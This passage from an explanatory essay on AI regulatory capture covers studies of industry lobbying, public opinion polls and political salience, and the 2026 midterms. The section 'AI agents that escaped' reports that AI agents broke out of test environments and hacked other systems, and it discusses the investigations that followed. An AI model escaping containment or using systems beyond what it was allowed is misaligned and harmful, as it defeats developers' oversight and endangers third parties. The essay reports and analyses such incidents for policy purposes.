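| Public relations | Address the public directly | Advertising against a proposed rule | 3–6 |
| Procedural obstruction | Use procedure to slow officials down | Repeatedly stalling a standards committee | 1 |
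| Information overload | Flood officials with similar messages | Organising a mass of favourable comments | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | Threatening to release embarrassing material about a policymaker | 0 |

The experts said some companies try to set the agenda by warning officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China, or by presenting safety and innovation as opposites. Some companies also prefer to argue over technical details. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows more about its own statistics and can always produce more of them. Wei and colleagues accept that technical discussion can improve a rule, but it can also exclude groups that have a stake in the outcome but lack engineers.

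Public records give some idea of the scale of advocacy. Industry organisations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. One interviewee pointed out that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry.

Most of the experts feared corrosive capture, which produces weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that entry barriers were a motive. One of the two thought developers had not yet sold enough for a protected market to matter to them, a reason that quickly became outdated. The other thought a regulatory barrier was irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, though many worried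 about how much influence the industry had.

The interviewees' answers are informed opinions, and the method may have affected them. A printed list makes it easier for interviewees to name channels they would not have thought of alone. The sample was not random, and people who work for advocacy groups may notice corporate lobbying more than their own. Experts also draw on the same news coverage. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, the former French minister who worked with Mistral, but their agreement adds little because the press had already covered that case.

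The interviews predate the political changes of 2025 and 2026, and some answers reflect that. No interviewee thought companies were seeking capture by changing the structure of government, which for Wei and colleagues includes federal rules that override better state ones. Two years later, the leading developers came closer to agreeing on a single set of national rules than on any other demand. Interviewees identified donations as important in only four interviews, but in 2025 investors and technology executives pledged tens of millions of dollars to political groups that favour the industry.

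### The remedies that Wei and colleagues propose

Their main recommendation is to build technical expertise in government and civil society with money from outside the industry. They would also give academics access to computing power and data, since researchers who borrow a company's computers may end up studying what is useful to the company. To counter information capture, they suggest reporting requirements and earlier access for other groups. One European expert thought the period before a legislative proposal exists was potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. Lall found the same thing in the history of Basel II.

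The experts had doubts about several remedies. Most thought disclosure rules would not be enough, although one cited American laws on lobbying and foreign agents as examples that work. Many considered targeted measures against cultural capture largely hopeless. Technical staff may also have mixed effects. The former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That is an improvement if the extreme proposals are bad, but companies have paid for some of these technical jobs, which makes it harder to tell good advice from company influence.

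Wei and colleagues call their remedies preliminary, and offer none for procedural obstruction.

### Coding the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used published reports instead of interviews. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and combined their notes with earlier research to produce a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

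- Direct influence on policy covers lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and economic threats against governments.
- Conflicting involvement includes the revolving door and officials who own part of a company they oversee.
- Market influence includes setting standards through a consortium or a monopoly, and organising small firms to oppose a policy.
- Elusion of law ranges from ignoring or misreading existing laws to bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers.
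- Discourse and epistemic influence covers attempts to shape knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what a technology can do and playing down its risks.

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from about 100 that experts had collected for their focus on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods: October 2023 to February 2024, around the British AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act; April to June 2024, around the summit in South Korea; and January to March 2025, around the one in France. In a summary, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 articles as coming from around these events, but only the Reuters reports were chosen that way.

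The team found the Reuters reports by searching Google News for AI policy in the United States, the EU and the UK, which gave 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained at least one word from a list, and chose Reuters because an earlier study had rated it the most reliable source. This left 683 articles, which they reduced by hand to 181 before sampling 75.

Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same mechanisms for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach when an article can have several labels, but a complete mismatch on a third of the articles suggests that applying the categories required a lot of judgement. In one case, a coder classed Mistral's partnership with a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government.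 The other disagreed, and they dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. The pairs settled all their disagreements this way and discarded any label they could not agree on.

The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the hand-collected articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. Eleven Reuters reports contained none. The ten most common mechanisms accounted for half of the total, and each belonged to one of three categories, direct influence on policy, elusion of law, or discourse and epistemic influence. The last two categories were the most frequent.

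Some of these instances would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Birhane and colleagues' examples of elusion of law include breaches of copyright and privacy law, and a company that made users either pay or agree to the use of their personal data. Breaking a law does not change it, and if a regulator then fines the company, regulation has worked. It would be capture if the company persuaded the regulator not to enforce the law. The search may also have inflated this category, because its headline words included "antitrust" and the names of nine companies or their owners, which made it more likely to find reports of legal trouble.

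The results depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-collected articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Overall, it appeared in about 12 percent, but that figure would have been about 21 percent if half the sample had been hand-collected. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the hand-collected articles and 5 percent of the Reuters reports.

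### The arguments that accompany influence

Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that, in their view, people used to justify capture. They found at least one in 49 of the articles and grouped the arguments into 11 types. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of all articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest, such as winning an AI race, came third, followed by arguments about competitiveness at 12 percent. Claims that existing rules are unclear or inconsistent appeared in 7 percent.

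The coding treats these arguments as cover for private interests, but some may be correct. A start-up founder and an economist could both believe that a licensing rule would slow research. The same difficulty affects one of the 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", which often occurred together with talk of competitiveness. A minister may worry about growth because a company persuaded them to, or because they won an election by promising jobs.

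The Reuters reports contained about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and three in early 2025, when President Trump had just returned to office. The rise may reflect greater influence, greater interest among journalists in the ties between technology companies and governments, or both. The samples are also small, with 26, 16 and 33 articles from the three periods.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes mechanisms and cannot show any effect on rules. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, but a count of news reports is not enough to support that conclusion.

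Their suggested remedies come partly from campaigns against the tobacco industry and include binding rules for contacts between governments and companies. Governments have already tried this across borders through the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which obliges members to protect health policy from the industry's interests. But few governments can yet assess a frontier model without its developer's help, while a health ministry doesn't need a cigarette maker's help to write a smoking ban.

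### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues' November 2026 study of comments on American AI policy bears most directly on information overload. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

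Industry's contribution looks better documented when trade associations are included. The associations cited government sources more than twice as often as individual businesses did, and legal sources more than three times as often. Companies may be leaving the formal argument to their associations.

Tran and colleagues found that businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, contrary to what they had expected and what earlier research had found in the food industry. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 produced 55 percent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Officials who want to avoid relying on one organisation's view should therefore watch for the few commenters of every kind who cite themselves often.

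These findings weaken the claim that companies overwhelm American regulators with technical comments, and they fit the interviews, in which only one expert raised information overload. They provide little evidence about the channels that experts named most. An agency has usually decided on the question before it asks for comments, so agenda-setting may already have happened. Few citations can also be a sign that officials depend on companies for information, since a company that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite and officials cannot check its claims.

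A comment's presence in the record does not show that it changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules that found about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research has found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Many of the government's requests for comment on AI have not yet led to a regulation, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments.

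### What the studies leave unproved

Advocacy came up in 13 of 17 interviews, while lobbying appeared in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The two results are compatible because neither measures how common a channel is. Lobbying mostly happens in private, where a congressional staffer may see it but a reporter usually does not, whereas a court case over copyright is public.

The three studies provide the most evidence on the part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture that concerns action by the industry. They document many attempts at influence but do not show that any of them changed a rule. Researchers who studied banking, by contrast, often knew the outcome and had to infer the influence.

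The public interest is also unsettled. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, their interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Broad agreement on preventing harm could support a claim that a safety rule was too weak, but not that a rule had sacrificed innovation to fairness or the reverse.

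None of the studies measures a shift in policy. Birhane and colleagues mention the best lead in their introduction, a complaint that each stage of drafting weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models until protections for human rights became optional. Comparing the published drafts can show whether the code was weakened in this way, but not whether companies caused it.

Very little of this work concerns international bodies. Wei and colleagues studied American policy and warn that capture in international institutions may look very different. Tran and colleagues used only American federal records. Birhane and colleagues covered the EU and chose periods around three international summits, but did not report separate results for the summits. Their search terms also omitted the G7, the UN, the Council of Europe and ISO.

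One anonymous employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately delaying work in AI standards bodies. This is the most specific claim about a cross-border process. The European standards turned out to be late, but the interview cannot show that companies caused the delay.

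## Opinion polls and political attention to AI

Of the four conditions that make capture more likely, low public attention seems to fit AI least well in late 2026. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, and candidates argued about it before the November elections. Whether this attention makes capture harder depends on which decisions people are watching.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined who shapes the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The main finding, given in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

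Takeover rules interest few voters or reporters, so a politician who opposes managers on them faces a hard fight and gains hardly any votes. Culpepper adds that parties therefore have little reason to develop their own expertise. Officials then rely on managers, who know the subject and may sit on the committees that consider the rules. Culpepper thinks tools such as expertise and committee seats matter more than campaign donations.

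*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that managers dominated. Reformers could call the committee a failure, but companies kept their defences against hostile buyers, as the managers had wanted.

In the earlier price example, public attention would lower the industry's political weight, *w*. If *w* fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the regulator's preferred price would fall from 52 to 40, still twice the competitive price of 20.

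### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a rule depends on how widely its costs and benefits are spread. The table shows his four types of politics, with an AI rule that would fit each.

| | A few benefit | Many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: a ban on open-weight models, which helps sellers of closed models | Entrepreneurial politics: compulsory outside tests of frontier models |
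| **Many pay** | Client politics: a licence that keeps newcomers out and raises prices | Majoritarian politics: a testing institute that taxpayers fund |

Most AI safety rules belong under entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would bear the costs and almost everyone would be a little safer. Olson's reasoning suggests that such rules should rarely pass. Wilson answered that a "policy entrepreneur", such as a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, can use a scandal or a disaster to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the United States in the 1960s. But corrosive capture becomes easier once the law has passed and the public has stopped paying attention.

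Entry-barrier capture is a form of client politics, which works best when those who lose from it don't notice. In AI, some of them have noticed, and start-ups, Meta and Nvidia objected to several of the 2026 proposals. Their objections moved those proposals towards interest-group politics.

The imbalance is greater across borders, because the benefits of a safety rule spread even further while developers in the United States and China still bear most of the costs.

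### What people told the pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27 percent thought the pace was about right.

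The same month, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The words "could potentially" cover even small chances, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still be somewhat concerned.

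Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, while 14 percent chose the reverse.

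*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five American surveys from March to October 2026, each with a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, though the wording of the question affected the size of the difference. When the Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, 52 percent said more concerned, 9 percent said more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle option. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said more harm while 34 percent said more good.

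Americans are unusual in this respect. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about products that use AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. These results suggest that fear of AI puts less pressure on many of the governments that would have to agree to an international rule. They do not show that Asian or Latin American voters would oppose strict rules for frontier models, since someone can like a translation app and still want such rules.

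### High concern and low priority

Culpepper's theory is about how much voters care about an issue relative to other issues, which a question about AI alone cannot measure. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey that tried to measure this. Of the 3,008 registered voters who answered between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues.

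Twenty-five percent of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly. This leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and did rank AI that highly. They are roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the rate among voters in general. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a leading political issue. Some may have thought that politicians could do nothing about it, or that the danger was far off.

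The survey predates the autumn's warnings and company proposals. A much higher figure on the same question now would be better evidence of rising salience than any of the polls about concern.

### The November elections

Before the midterm elections, both parties had reason to think that voters wanted stricter AI rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI.

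Neither party was clearly more trusted on AI. Quinnipiac found that 42 percent trusted the Democrats more and 29 percent the Republicans. AP-NORC found 23 percent for the Democrats and 21 percent for the Republicans, with 39 percent trusting neither. The samples differed, but the answer options probably explain more of the gap between the polls, because Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it.

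The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported in March that the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had put tens of millions of dollars into electing sympathetic candidates and lobbying for light regulation. It also reported that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Voters with these concerns may support candidates who have no opinion on how to test frontier models.

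The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the campaign. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), treats it as a newly prominent issue and expects it to lead the next Congress's agenda. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), doubts that it decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer adds that the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups favouring safety did well. These results may be a sign of AI's influence on voters, but such groups choose whom to support, so some of their success may come from correctly guessing who would win.

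For Culpepper's theory, legislators' beliefs about AI's effect on votes matter more than the true effect. A later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), argues that voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. If members of Congress believe that AI cost their colleagues seats, they will be more reluctant to do the industry a favour, even if that belief is wrong. In Transformer's view, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

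### AI agents that escaped

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some of their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Developers use these closed-off environments to see what an agent will do without putting others at risk. Mattli and Woods's theory predicts that such visible failures will broaden demand for rules, and the public can understand an escape much more easily than a benchmark score.

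The polls give little sign that the escapes changed public opinion of AI. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue agents, but the balance of views on whether AI does more harm or good had barely changed since March. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent of respondents held that view in February, close to AP-NORC's 64 percent in September, although Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer. Even in September, 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents.

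YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rise in concern, but YouGov recruits its panel from volunteers, and Roser left out such surveys because they can be badly biased. The escapes may also have increased attention without changing opinions, by giving people who were already uneasy a reason to raise the subject.

Governments did respond. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes an American consumer-protection investigation that had begun in the summer. The European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations.

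On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN had been working on AI governance long before the escapes, so the timing of his call does not show that they prompted it. Guterres cannot oblige any government to act on it. Four days before the call, according to Bloomberg, Trump had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

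So far these responses consist of investigations under existing powers and a request for negotiations. They are evidence that officials felt pressure, but not that the pressure has produced a binding international rule.

AI escapes are also harder to notice than shipwrecks. Anyone on the Breton coast could see the oil from the *Amoco Cadiz*, but an escape may remain unknown unless the developer or the victim reports it. Rules on reporting incidents therefore affect how much attention AI gets. A company that weakened those rules would make it harder for a policy entrepreneur to find the next scandal.

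### The rooms where experts draft rules

Someone can follow AI news closely without having heard of JTC 21, the European standards committee. Poll questions cover the technology, the companies and the parties, so the results provide little information about who is watching the experts who write the detailed requirements.

Technical details can determine whether a popular law works. Suppose a law requires developers to test for dangerous behaviour and leaves the number of test runs to a standards committee. If a model behaves dangerously in one run out of 100, ten runs will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), while 500 runs will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Voters who wanted the law would probably never hear about the committee's choice.

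Public pressure may even move decisions into expert committees, because a legislature that has to act quickly can pass a general duty and leave the details to experts. Culpepper (2021) argues that letting companies appoint many of the experts creates a bias in favour of business. On obscure issues, nobody is likely to challenge that bias unless businesses disagree among themselves.

American voters are divided over who should oversee AI. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten wanted AI to be developed carefully. When asked who should oversee it, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

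How much press coverage the standards committees and the network of AI institutes receive is a separate question, and the answer cannot be inferred from their technical subject matter alone. A researcher could count the news reports that mention each body and check whether they appeared before the experts had settled the text. Reporters covered the Council of Europe negotiations while governments were still arguing, and the dispute over Microsoft's file format drew attention to standards committees that are normally obscure. The press can cover such bodies, but its attention may come too late or focus on a single dispute.

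### How loud politics can help companies

Business sometimes wins even when an issue has the public's attention. Culpepper (2021) cites a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations described the tax as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. The press took up the argument, which helped turn voters against the proposal. Large AI companies could similarly put start-ups at the front of a campaign against safety rules. But Swiss business lost public votes on immigration and executive pay despite being united and well funded.

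Fear can also help companies, because frightened voters may accept a rule that only the largest developers can meet, or one whose details they have not examined. Most Americans want independent safety standards, but the poll question did not define "independent", and an industry-funded body might call itself that. The companies' poor reputation would make this harder, since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

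The argument from national rivalry seems to persuade leaders more than voters. Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, but slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents considered competition with China highly important for AI policy. In the Fox News poll, only two in ten preferred rapid development in order to stay ahead of countries such as China. The argument could still help a company if its home government's negotiators believe it.

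Rushed rule-making favours groups that already have a text prepared. California's legislators relied partly on industry language when they hurried the 2018 privacy act through, and negotiators who tried to meet Guterres's one-year deadline might do the same. Several frontier developers have already published detailed frameworks, while many governments have few specialists who could write an alternative.

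Governments may also protect the companies their economies depend on, however noisy politics becomes. Culpepper (2021) describes research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Ireland, where successive governments kept taxes favourable for American technology companies and defended their interests in EU negotiations. In Hungary, amid noisy politics, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but continued to make deals with German carmakers.

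Public pressure can also divide an industry. After the 2008 crisis, once large British banks realised that the government would impose structural reforms, each concentrated on the parts that affected its own business. Governments can use such divisions to pass stricter rules. AI developers already disagree about open weights and the pace of development, so public pressure might divide them too. But a company that bargains alone may still obtain an exemption that suits its own models, and the public may not notice the exemption in a law it broadly supports.
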